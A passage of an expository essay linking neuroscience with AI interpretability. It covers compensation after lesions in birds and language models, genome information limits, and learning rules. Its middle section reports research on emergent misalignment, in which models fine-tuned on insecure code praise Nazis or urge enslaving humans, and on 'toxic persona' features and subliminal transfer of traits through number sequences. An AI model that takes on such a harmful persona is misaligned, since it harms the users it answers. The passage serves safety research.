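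At every step, the result also depends on how the researchers measured it. Hu and colleagues intend researchers to revisit the steps, because later results may show that the initial choice of parts was wrong.

Even when we know that a system uses a representation, it is difficult to show that the representation plays a particular role, because the rest of the system reacts to an intervention. Hu and colleagues give two examples, one from songbirds and one from language models.

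### Birds that recover their songs

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied zebra finches, which learn a courtship song when young and repeat it with little change as adults. A brain area called Nif sends signals to another area, HVC, which is thought to control the timing of the song. When the researchers silenced Nif with a drug, the birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had lost their normal structure and resembled the babbling of young birds. Injecting the drug just above Nif had no such effect.

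This seems to show that Nif helps to produce the song. But when they permanently destroyed Nif in five other birds, the birds began singing again two days later, with songs much like their old ones. The birds had not sung in between, so they could not have relearned the song through practice.

To find out what had happened, the researchers recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds with nearly complete damage, HVC's activity dropped immediately and some of the first songs were badly degraded. Both returned to normal over the next few days. In a computer model, neurons that had lost their input from Nif recovered in a similar way once they became easier to activate. This supports the idea that HVC readjusted itself, though Otchy and colleagues do not rule out other explanations.

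They conclude that HVC needs Nif's input to keep working properly but does not get the song from it. They call an area like Nif permissive, as opposed to an instructive area, which supplies information that the behaviour requires. Losing a permissive area can therefore disrupt a behaviour even though the information for it comes from elsewhere.

They found the same pattern in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Briefly interfering with the motor cortex ruined the timing, but rats whose motor cortex had been destroyed performed normally when tested several days later. In one rat that underwent both procedures, a small dose of the drug disrupted the skill, but later destroying the area had no visible effect after ten days.

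Permanent damage can also mislead, because recovery does not prove that the missing part did nothing. *Methods matter*, a review of such techniques, describes two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Losing either one causes an animal only temporary problems, but losing both causes lasting ones. Someone who removed one area at a time might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

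A behaviour may also return without the activity that originally produced it. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently silenced inhibitory neurons in the HVC of zebra finches. The song became unrecognisable within ten days but later recovered, although brain activity had only partly returned to its earlier pattern.

### Language models that compensate at once

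Language models also compensate for damage, but without any time to recover. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer, another layer made up for part of the loss. The effect occurred even in models trained without dropout, which might be expected to produce backups because it makes a model cope with missing units during training.

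Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. Later parts of the model usually restored some of the lost effect, but how much they restored varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes they overcorrected.

Removing a head can have a smaller effect than expected even when no other part takes over its work, because the model rescales its activity to a standard size before producing its output. Suppose the activity has a component of 4 in favour of the right word and 3 in an unrelated direction. Its length is 5, so after rescaling the right word's component is 4/5 = 0.8. Removing a head that contributed 2 of the 4 leaves 2 and 3, with a length of about 3.6, so the right word's component becomes about 0.55 after rescaling. If the scale had stayed the same, it would have fallen to 2/5 =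 0.4.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) examines another mechanism, in a model that completes sentences such as "After Ana and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to". Three attention heads copy the name "Ana" to the output, while two later heads work against such copying. The researchers measured what each later part contributed before the three copying heads were removed (x) and afterwards (y). Its share of the repair is

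(y − x) / (sum of y − x over all later parts)

Suppose an opposing head's contribution goes from −1 to 0 after the removal, and another head's goes from 1 to 2. Each accounts for half of the repair, but the first has only stopped opposing the name, while the second does more to produce it. In the real model, the two opposing heads accounted for 39% of the repair.

Silencing Nif therefore makes it look more important to the song than it is, because HVC has not yet adjusted, while removing an attention head can make the head look less important than it is, because other parts of the model have already responded. In a language model, researchers can measure those responses directly, or hold the other parts at their original activity to see what the head contributes by itself, but they can't do either for a whole brain.

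Neuroscientists can still learn a lot by comparing interventions. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice that had to remember briefly which movement to make. Activity in an area found on both sides of the brain predicts the coming movement. When the researchers briefly silenced this area on one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the mouse had to move. Each side could apparently keep the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown.

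## Tracing unexpected behaviour to training data through internal features

Researchers can trace a behaviour through an internal feature back to training data by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on data they have chosen, and comparing its behaviour and internal activity before and after. The best-studied case began with an accidental discovery.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

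In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming. Each reply contained code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the reply did not mention. The fine-tuned model then produced harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazis, dangerous medical advice and calls to enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

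*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the behaviour originally appeared at a rate of 20% on eight questions, which Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and at 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is a better guide to how common the behaviour was.

Betley and colleagues also used two control data sets, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither produced the effect. The first contained secure code, so fine-tuning on code does not by itself make a model misbehave. In the second, the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes, so writing insecure code did not seem to be enough either. The controls differed from the original data set in that the assistant was helping the user rather than quietly harming them.

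Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the second control, the educational training, did lead GPT-4.1 to give misaligned answers when the test questions included cues from that training, such as a statement that the task was educational. They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data, under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 25% when an instruction to answer as a Python string preceded the question. The context of the bad examples can thus affect when a model misbehaves as well as whether it does.

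### A feature for villainous characters

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for a link between insecure code and praise for Nazis. The team, at OpenAI, first showed that wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects has a similar effect, while correct answers to the same requests do not. They then searched for the responsible features in four steps:

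1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity of a middle layer while GPT-4o processed text from its original training. This gave 2.1 million features.
2. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 questions that might elicit bad answers, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features, adding its direction to the layer's activity. They kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.
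4. They examined the texts that activated these ten features most.

The most effective feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally dubious characters and to users who try to get round a model's restrictions by asking it to play a character. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced such answers.

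Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning strengthens a harmful one because that makes the bad code more likely and so lowers the loss, but the same character also says other harmful things. An invented example shows why gradient descent might favour this route. Let p be the strength of the persona, let q be the strength of a feature that affects only code, and let the score for insecure code be

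s = 2p + q

The persona has twice as much effect on the score, so each training step changes p twice as much as q. If both start at 0 and the score has to rise by 5, training ends with p = 2 and q = 1. Everything else that p promotes also becomes more likely, even though none of it appeared in the training examples. If the user asks for insecure code, an ordinary helpful assistant would already supply it, so the error is smaller and training raises p less. In Dretske's terms, fine-tuning is the structuring cause of the harmful answer, and a later question about making money is the triggering cause.

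To see whether the feature could give early warning, the team varied the share of bad examples in a data set of 6,000. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were insecure code or subtly wrong health advice. Misaligned answers didn't appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Measuring the feature revealed a change that the behavioural test missed, but it still required fine-tuning a model on each mixture.

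The feature also distinguished every misaligned model in the main experiments from every aligned one. This evidence is weakened because the researchers had ranked the features using nine of the same misaligned models and knew which misbehaviour to look for. When they ran a version of the first comparison using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions, the toxic persona was still among the 100 features that had risen most. Different data sets activated different combinations of features, and no single feature reproduced any model's full pattern of misbehaviour.

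### Starting from a description of the trait

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic start from a written description of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophantic". Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain the method. Researchers instruct a model to show the trait in some answers and its opposite in others, and a second model discards answers that are incoherent or do not follow the instruction. The persona vector is the difference between two averages:

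v = (average activity in evil answers) − (average activity in harmless answers)

As in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, they then add multiples of this difference to the model's activity to strengthen the trait, or subtract them to suppress it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that suppression can counteract traits that fine-tuning introduced by mistake.

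Persona vectors allow a stronger kind of prediction than the early warning from the toxic persona. *Concept Influence* (2026) credits the Anthropic team with showing that the vectors can identify fine-tuning data that will give a model a particular trait. If the vector is taken from the model before fine-tuning, developers can screen the data without training on them first.

Researchers can also rank training examples without identifying any feature. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses the gradients of individual examples to estimate how much each affects misalignment. Training on the highest-ranked examples produced more misalignment than training on the lowest-ranked, but the rankings did not explain why. Wrong and assertive answers tended to rank higher, yet selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by rank. A persona vector does suggest a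 possible reason, which researchers can test by steering.

### How well the findings hold up

The behaviour replicates in large models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code made alignment worse in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced the behaviour in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Smaller models may show it too rarely for such tests to detect. In a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found misaligned answers 2.1% of the time after training on insecure code and almost never after training on secure code.

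Seemingly minor properties of the data can matter a great deal. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in reply length was the main reason a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model at once. OpenAI's team had reported a similarly fast recovery, with misaligned answers almost gone after 35 training steps on secure code. That experiment would be worth repeating with reply lengths matched.

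The internal account has held up fairly well. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on bad medical, legal and security advice, which made 17% to 35% of their answers misaligned. They chose about 30 features per model whose activity had changed and whose descriptions suggested a role in misbehaviour. Steering with about a fifth of these made well-behaved models misaligned. The most effective feature, for a "harmful jailbreak persona", produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% from fine-tuning the same model. Random features from the same pool of changed features, tested in three of the models, almost never had this effect.

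Strengthening a feature can also reduce misalignment. One model's misalignment fell from 22.9% to 1.7% when a feature for describing oneself as an assistant was strengthened. But how much a feature's activity had risen during fine-tuning did not predict how well adjusting that feature steered the model's behaviour.

The timing is harder to explain. Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment in seven training runs of open models, and it appeared only after the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. They conclude that the misalignment comes from training for too long. But in the invented example, the persona and the coding skill grow together. Both accounts could be right if the persona strengthens early but affects behaviour only later, as OpenAI's 5% mixtures suggest. Measuring the persona at each saved checkpoint would show whether this happens.

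### A rival explanation based on distance

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that nobody needs an evil persona to explain these results. They ran the models before fine-tuning and recorded their activity on both the training requests and a set of 822 test questions. For each test question they then calculated

distance = 1 − cos(activity on the question, average activity on the training requests)

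Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the closer a question was to the training requests, the more harmful the answer was after fine-tuning. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set, but only −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. Differences in how open-ended the questions were may explain some of this correlation, since open-ended questions tended to be closer to three of the four data sets, though not to insecure code. The researchers also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

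Distance predicts which questions will get harmful answers, but it doesn't explain why the answers are harmful. In OpenAI's experiments, the correct and incorrect replies answered the same requests, so a distance calculated from the requests is identical for both data sets. Yet only the incorrect replies caused misalignment. The explanation must therefore involve the replies, and the persona features are a reasonable candidate.

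Li and colleagues have better evidence against a single direction for misalignment in general. They found a direction in a model trained on insecure code, and removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice raised that model's misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. They also show that models instructed to be evil do not follow the distance rule, with correlations ranging from −0.66 to +0.69 depending on the model. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning replaces the assistant with one evil character on every question, but it is compatible with a persona that becomes active mainly in contexts like the training data, which is what Dubiński and colleagues found.

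### Owls in number sequences

A person reading the insecure code would see that it was flawed, but in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case where reading the data would not help. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls. The preference did not transfer when the two models had started from different random weights.

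Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting point. A toy network with two weights and two outputs illustrates the idea:

number output = w₁ + w₂

owl output = w₁

Both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises w₁ to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student starts from the same weights and learns only to match the teacher's number output. Gradient descent raises both of the student's weights equally until each is 0.5. The student's owl output is now 0.5, although none of its training examples were about owls.

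The same thing happens with any number of weights. If the teacher has changed only a little and the student takes one small step with squared error as its loss, then approximately

(student's change) · (teacher's change) = η × (sum of squared changes in the teacher's outputs)

The dot means multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding up the results. The right-hand side is never negative, so the student does not move away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about. The formula does not guarantee that a particular trait will pass to the student. For example, in a model whose owl output depended on a third weight, learning the numbers would leave that output at 0.

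A reader could not have detected the teacher's preference for owls in the numbers, and the training recipe is the same with or without that preference. To predict the result, someone with the complete data set and the recipe would also need to know how the teacher produced the data and how the student's starting weights connect numbers with owls.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found an internal feature that carries the trait. They measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" shifted the teacher's average activity, and how fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's. The two shifts became increasingly similar during training, which did not happen when the teacher had no such instruction. Removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the shift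 in the student after training removed more than half of the preference.

The shift also helped predict which preferences would pass to students. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues steered the original model directly and compared the result with what a student learned from numbers. The rank correlation was 0.75 in one model. Steering could not make that model prefer four of the animals, and students did not learn to prefer those four either.

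An October 2026 study complicates the claim that the models must share a start. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of students from small Pythia models on number sequences. They counted how many came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
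|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start, but a shared start makes a large difference when students learn from number sequences. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at language. When students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word instead of from number sequences, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

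Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers. These preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. So part of the signal can lie in number frequencies, which anyone could count, though nobody could tell from the counts that they reflected a preference for dogs or elephants.

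Researchers still disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Blank and colleagues think it needs an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Tang and colleagues obtained it in one Pythia model with plain gradient descent on all the weights, so neither LoRA nor such an optimizer is always required. They also found that steering no longer helped to predict transfer once they controlled for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal.

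### Where the persona came from

A persona feature can explain how a few thousand coding examples changed a model's answers about other subjects, but fine-tuning did not create the feature. OpenAI's team could steer GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature before fine-tuning it on any bad code. The feature came from the model's earlier training, which used far more text.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four persona vectors through saved checkpoints of OLMo-3, a language model with 7 billion weights. They first extracted usable vectors after only 0.22% of its original training. The vectors may have formed even earlier, since the method works only once a model can write coherent text. These early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, yet they could still steer the finished assistant. The "evil" trait reached its full steering effect early, while "humorous"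 had barely emerged by the end.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, to find out what kind of text might have produced them. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The companies that made the four models have not published their training data, so the pages came from a similar public collection. A page that activates a feature also may not have helped to form it.

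The team then fine-tuned models on these pages to see whether they would cause misalignment. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, even after the team tidied the pages into replies, and in the 4.6% case about a third of all answers were incoherent. When another model used the pages as inspiration for new questions and answers, the rate reached 10.4%, with few incoherent answers. Fine-tuning the same model on question-and-answer pairs inspired by random pages gave a rate of 4.0%. The subject of the pages therefore matters, but so does either the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text.

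A direct test would add or remove such pages during the original training, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a related experiment that changed what the original training text said about AI. All four models still became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful data sets, and no version of the text gave consistent protection. Because the experiment changed what the text said about AI, it does not rule out stories about human villains as the source.

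*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a more controlled test with small models and artificial tasks. Each task had two variants, one of which later stood in for misbehaviour. The researchers varied how much of that variant the models saw in their original training. This had little effect on how far the misbehaviour spread after fine-tuning for an easy task, but it mattered for a hard one, perhaps because the models needed the earlier examples to build the necessary representations.

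## Whether brains are built by processes like those that train networks

GPT-4o already had a villainous persona before it was fine-tuned on insecure code. An animal's experience also acts on a brain that already contains much that came from evolution and growth. When Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying learning and development, they assume that this inherited part is compact and that experience supplies most of the rest through a learning rule. The evidence supports some of these assumptions better than others.

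### What the genome could list

Lillicrap and Kording estimate that human DNA contains at most 6 × 10⁹ bits of information, because it has about 3 × 10⁹ chemical letters and specifying which of the four kinds each letter is takes two bits. They think the useful amount is much smaller, because DNA is highly redundant and most of its roughly 20,000 genes have nothing to do with the brain. But nobody knows how much information the DNA outside the genes contributes.

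The neuroscientist Anthony Zador compares this limit with the size of the brain's wiring diagram. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ synapses (connections) each, or 10¹⁴ synapses in all. Picking out one target neuron from 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a complete list would need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

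This is about 620,000 times the limit for DNA. Zador's list leaves out the strengths of the connections, which would add a few bits each. A cleverer list could be shorter, since the order of a neuron's synapses doesn't matter and most connections may be local. Neither saving comes close to closing the gap:

| Assumption | Bits per synapse | Multiple of the DNA limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any neuron can be a target | 37 | 620,000 |
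| The same, ignoring order | 28 | 470,000 |
| Order ignored, and targets only among the nearest 100,000 neurons | 8 | 130,000 |

The genome therefore can't list the connections of a human brain one by one, but this doesn't show that experience determines them. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size without learning, and chance events during growth could determine many other connections.

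The limit also doesn't show that the inherited part is short enough for a person to understand. The limit is 750 megabytes, more than the 400 megabytes taken up by an image network with 100 million weights. Evidence that the brain's recipe is as compact as a few pages of code would have to come from what the genome specifies.

### From genome to wiring

In a very small nervous system, the genome may specify nearly everything. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and its wiring is largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate that a table of all possible connections would take about 90,000 bits, or a few times that if it included connection strengths. The worm's genome can hold up to 200 million bits.

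Larger brains have to rely on wiring rules. Growing nerve fibres use molecular markers on the surfaces of cells to find their destinations. Some circuits repeat many times, so one set of instructions can serve for all of them. Zador notes that the visual and auditory cortex are wired quite similarly, and neuroscientists have long speculated that the whole cortex consists of copies of one basic circuit. Some rules, such as those that wire the retina, do not depend on experience. Others use neural activity to organise the connections, and simple rules of this kind can produce the regular arrangement of cells in visual cortex that prefer edges at different angles.

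These rules resemble the architecture in a training recipe. The designers of convolutional networks, for example, took the idea of local, repeated connections partly from the visual system. But Shuvaev and colleagues point out that repeated modules alone don't explain how a spider can build a web or why a rat fears the smell of a fox it has never met.

### Behaviour that animals do not have to learn

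In an essay published a month after Lillicrap and Kording's paper, Zador challenges the idea that most of what matters in a brain comes from experience. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. His most convincing example is deer mice, because it separates inheritance from upbringing. Closely related species dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

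He also explains why evolution would favour such abilities. A species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth would have an advantage over an otherwise similar competitor that starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. More of its members would survive to breed, and they would breed sooner. Learning is useful when the world changes within an animal's lifetime. A fruit-eating animal could inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit trees are.

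Inherited and learned parts often work together. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus begin to map the space, each becoming active in a particular place. The ability to make such maps is innate, but rats learn a new map for each new environment. Similarly, monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them at first sight, but they have to learn to recognize individual faces.

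Zador doubts that animals learn in the way image classifiers do. One network was trained on more than 10 million labelled examples to answer questions about pictures. A child who asked one question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to get that many answers. The contrast is weaker for language models, which, like animals, learn mostly from unlabelled material.

His more lasting point is that a network's training combines two processes that are separate in animals. Evolution is a slow outer loop that favors animals that leave more offspring, and learning is a fast inner loop within each lifetime. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would describe the training of networks as well as "supervised learning" does. If so, the genetic instructions for building a brain differ from the code for an untrained network, because they already contain knowledge about the animal's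 world.

Zador's examples show that some knowledge is innate, but they do not measure how much of a brain's organisation it accounts for. He also describes humans as outliers who may spend more time learning than any other animal. Lillicrap and Kording's examples were mostly human, and included knowledge that has to be learned, such as what a balloon is. Zador's argument is therefore a stronger objection to treating a spider's brain as a trained network than to treating a person's brain as one.

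### Compressing a network into a small genome

It is not obvious that a genome much smaller than a wiring diagram could encode a specific skill. Zador, Shuvaev and their colleagues tested whether this is possible by using one network, the "genome", to generate the weights of a much larger one. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the method works as follows:

1. Every unit gets a ten-digit binary label. A pixel's label gives its position in the image, and a hidden unit's label is simply its number.
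2. The genome network takes the labels of two units as input and outputs the weight of the connection between them.
3. The researchers train the large network briefly on digits, then train the genome network to reproduce the resulting weights.
4. They use the genome network to generate a new set of weights for the large network, and repeat steps 3 and 4, 500 times in all.

The large network has 636,010 weights and biases. One version of the genome network has only 1,973 parameters, so it compresses the large network 322-fold. The researchers tested each large network straight after generating its weights, without further training:

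| Task (guessing would give 10%) | Compression | Accuracy without further training | Accuracy after ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played nearly as well from the start as a fully trained one. A simulated cheetah ran well from the start when its network was compressed only 4.9-fold, and modestly worse with more compression.

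When the researchers shuffled the weights of the digit network, its initial accuracy fell to chance. This accuracy therefore depended on which connection had which weight, not just on the overall range of weights.

A compressed network started out performing better but did not learn the same task any faster. How much it helped with other tasks depended on which features the compression had preserved. A generated network trained on digits was slightly slower to learn to recognise clothes than a random one. But when the researchers generated only the first layer of a network for photographs and then trained the whole network on house numbers, it reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when they copied that layer directly, without compression. Compression seems to have preserved features in the early layer that are useful for many images.

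These experiments show that some skilled networks have short descriptions, as an inherited skill requires, but not that evolution could find such descriptions in the same way. The method copies what the large network has learned back into the genome. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, though they argue that the overall effect resembles natural selection. The compression also falls well short of the 130,000-fold or more that a human brain would need. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest possible genome network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, but a network of that size might not encode anything useful.

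The result gives some support to Lillicrap and Kording's argument, because it shows that an inherited description can be compact. However, the 1,973 numbers already contain knowledge about digits, so they differ in kind from a general learning program, and they are no easier to interpret.

### Why backpropagation is hard for neurons

Whatever an animal inherits, it also learns, and neuroscientists do not know by what rule. Backpropagation works very well in artificial networks, but a brain would find it hard to carry out exactly. In the snout example, gradient descent changes each incoming weight in proportion to

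error × v × x

where x is the weight's input and v is the strength of the unit's connection to the output. A computer program can simply look up v. In a brain, v would belong to a synapse onto another cell, and ordinary signals cross that synapse in only one direction. Separate feedback connections could carry the error backwards, but their strengths would have to match those of the forward connections and keep matching as those changed. Stephen Grossberg identified this difficulty, known as the weight transport problem, in 1987.

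Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, review the main alternatives:

- Hebbian learning strengthens connections between cells that are active together. It needs no error signal, but on its own it usually fails to train deep networks.
- Perturbation makes small random changes and keeps those that improve the result. It is very slow in large networks.
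- Feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed, random connections.
- Information alignment lets the feedback connections change too, partly by Hebbian learning, so that they come to suit the forward ones.
- Target propagation, a related approach, trains feedback connections to preserve information between neighbouring layers and uses them to tell each layer what its activity should have been.

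It may seem surprising that random feedback can work at all. The smallest linear network, with a weight c into its hidden unit and a weight d out of it, shows why. Feedback alignment replaces d with a fixed number b in the equation for c:

τ dc/dt = b(s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

If both weights start at 0, these equations imply that d always equals c²/(2b), so the forward weight d takes the same sign as the feedback weight b, even though b is arbitrary. With s = 1 and b = 0.5, both weights grow until they equal 1 and the network gives the right output. With b = −0.5, both settle at −1, and the output is again right because their product is still 1. In larger networks, the forward and feedback weights agree only approximately, and how well the networks learn varies.

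A brain might not need to inherit its feedback pathways ready-made. Michalowski (2026), in *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*, describes MIT simulations in which randomly connected units followed simple rules for when and how to change their connections, and organised themselves into a network that learns. If something similar happens in the cortex, the genome has less to specify, but the simulations show only that this is possible.

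### Teaching signals in mouse cortex

All these alternatives except Hebbian learning and perturbation require each neuron to receive its own signal about how to change. Dopamine and similar chemicals do not provide this, because they carry much the same signal to many cells at once. To look for individual signals, experimenters have to know which neurons should become more active and which less, but this is not known for ordinary behaviour.

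Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and their colleagues solved this problem by choosing how each neuron would affect a task. In a study published in *Nature* in February 2026 and described by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, they connected eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex to a brain-computer interface. Activity in some of these neurons moved a visual display towards the target, and activity in the others moved it away. The mouse saw the display and got a sugary reward for success. Within a week, mice learned to activate the first group and keep the second quiet.

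The researchers recorded from the neurons' cell bodies and from their dendrites, the branches that receive input, using a microscope and fluorescent indicators. As the mice learned, the dendrites of the two groups received opposite error signals. When the researchers inhibited these signals, the mice failed to learn. Harnett calls this the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from instructions specific to each neuron.

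The interface corresponds to v in the formula, since it was positive for one group of neurons and negative for the other. The opposite signals suggest that the feedback depended on this sign. Fixed random feedback doesn't easily explain that, because feedback alignment requires the forward weights to adjust to the feedback, and here the experimenters had fixed the forward weights. But the mice could have discovered the sign by some method other than backpropagation. The experiment also covered only neurons that controlled the display directly, so it doesn't show whether equally precise signals reach neurons several steps further back, where backpropagation has its greatest advantage.

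The failure to learn is harder to interpret than the recordings. Inhibiting dendrites might stop a mouse from learning by removing the instructions or by changing how the cells respond to everything else, and the zebra finches' loss of their song is ambiguous in the same way. Reversing the roles of the two groups halfway through learning would be a useful further test, since true error signals should then reverse too.

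Other recordings show why studies of dendrites need careful controls. Benezra, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning enhances behaviorally relevant representations in apical dendrites*, found that learning in mice strengthened the dendrites' representation of information relevant to behaviour. This change could be a result of learning rather than a signal that instructs it. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* (2026) examined dendrites in mouse premotor cortex during motor learning. The researchers warn that impulses travelling back from the cell body may have contributed to the signals, and suspect that most of the activity coincided with the cell's own firing. Harnett's team recorded from dendrites and cell bodies at the same time, which helps to distinguish signals sent to a cell from the effects of its own activity.

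### Identifying a learning rule from recordings

If neuroscientists find teaching signals, they will still need to work out which learning rule uses them. Nayebi and colleagues asked whether recordings could reveal a learning rule, beginning with artificial networks, whose rules are known. They trained 1,056 networks to recognise images or spoken words, using ten architectures and four learning rules. Two of the rules used backpropagation, one with ordinary gradient descent with momentum and the other with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. The other two were feedback alignment and information alignment.

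They saved each network at 21 points during training and calculated simple statistics for every layer, such as the average and spread of its weights or activity. Then they trained classifiers to identify the learning rule from these statistics. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It hardly ever mistook one rule for another, whereas guessing would have been right 25% of the time. When classifiers did make errors, they mostly confused the two versions of backpropagation.

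Each layer counted as a separate example, so the ordinary test could include layers from networks whose other layers the random forest had been trained on. A harder test kept every network with a particular architecture out of the training data, and the random forest did only slightly worse. It could also distinguish gradient descent from information alignment when both produced networks of similar accuracy, so it was not relying only on differences in accuracy.

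Neuroscientists can never record so completely. To see how much this matters, Nayebi and colleagues added noise and sampled as few as 0.003% of the units, a proportion they compare with recording several hundred cells in the visual system. The effects differed by type of measurement:

| Measurement | Comparable measurement in a brain | Effect of noise and partial sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Strengths of synapses | Useful if measurements are very precise, but even modest noise does harm |
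| Activity | Firing of neurons | The most robust |
| Change in a layer's output when its input changes | Paired recordings from connected cells | Easily disrupted |

This helps neuroscientists, who can record activity much more easily than they can measure synapses. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. Estimating an average over many neurons requires only a large enough sample, which can contain different cells each day if the cells are roughly interchangeable.

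Learning rules were also easier to identify from a few samples spread widely over training than from the same number taken close together. A classifier trained on one third of the learning period did worse on the other two thirds. Earlier work had found that average responses in the visual cortex of adult macaques could not distinguish many kinds of learning rule, even for a fixed architecture. Neuroscientists probably need recordings made while an animal is learning, much as Saphra needs checkpoints from training.

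The classifier would probably be less successful with real brains. The test with noise compared only feedback alignment and information alignment, in one architecture. The networks using feedback alignment also had a lower learning rate (0.001 instead of 0.125) and a different method of setting the step size, so the classifier may have partly detected these settings instead of the type of feedback. More importantly, the classifier always chooses one of the rules it was trained on, even if the cortex uses a rule that nobody has simulated. Researchers would need to give it a way to reject every candidate, and then test the rule it chooses by intervention.

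### What brains might be optimising

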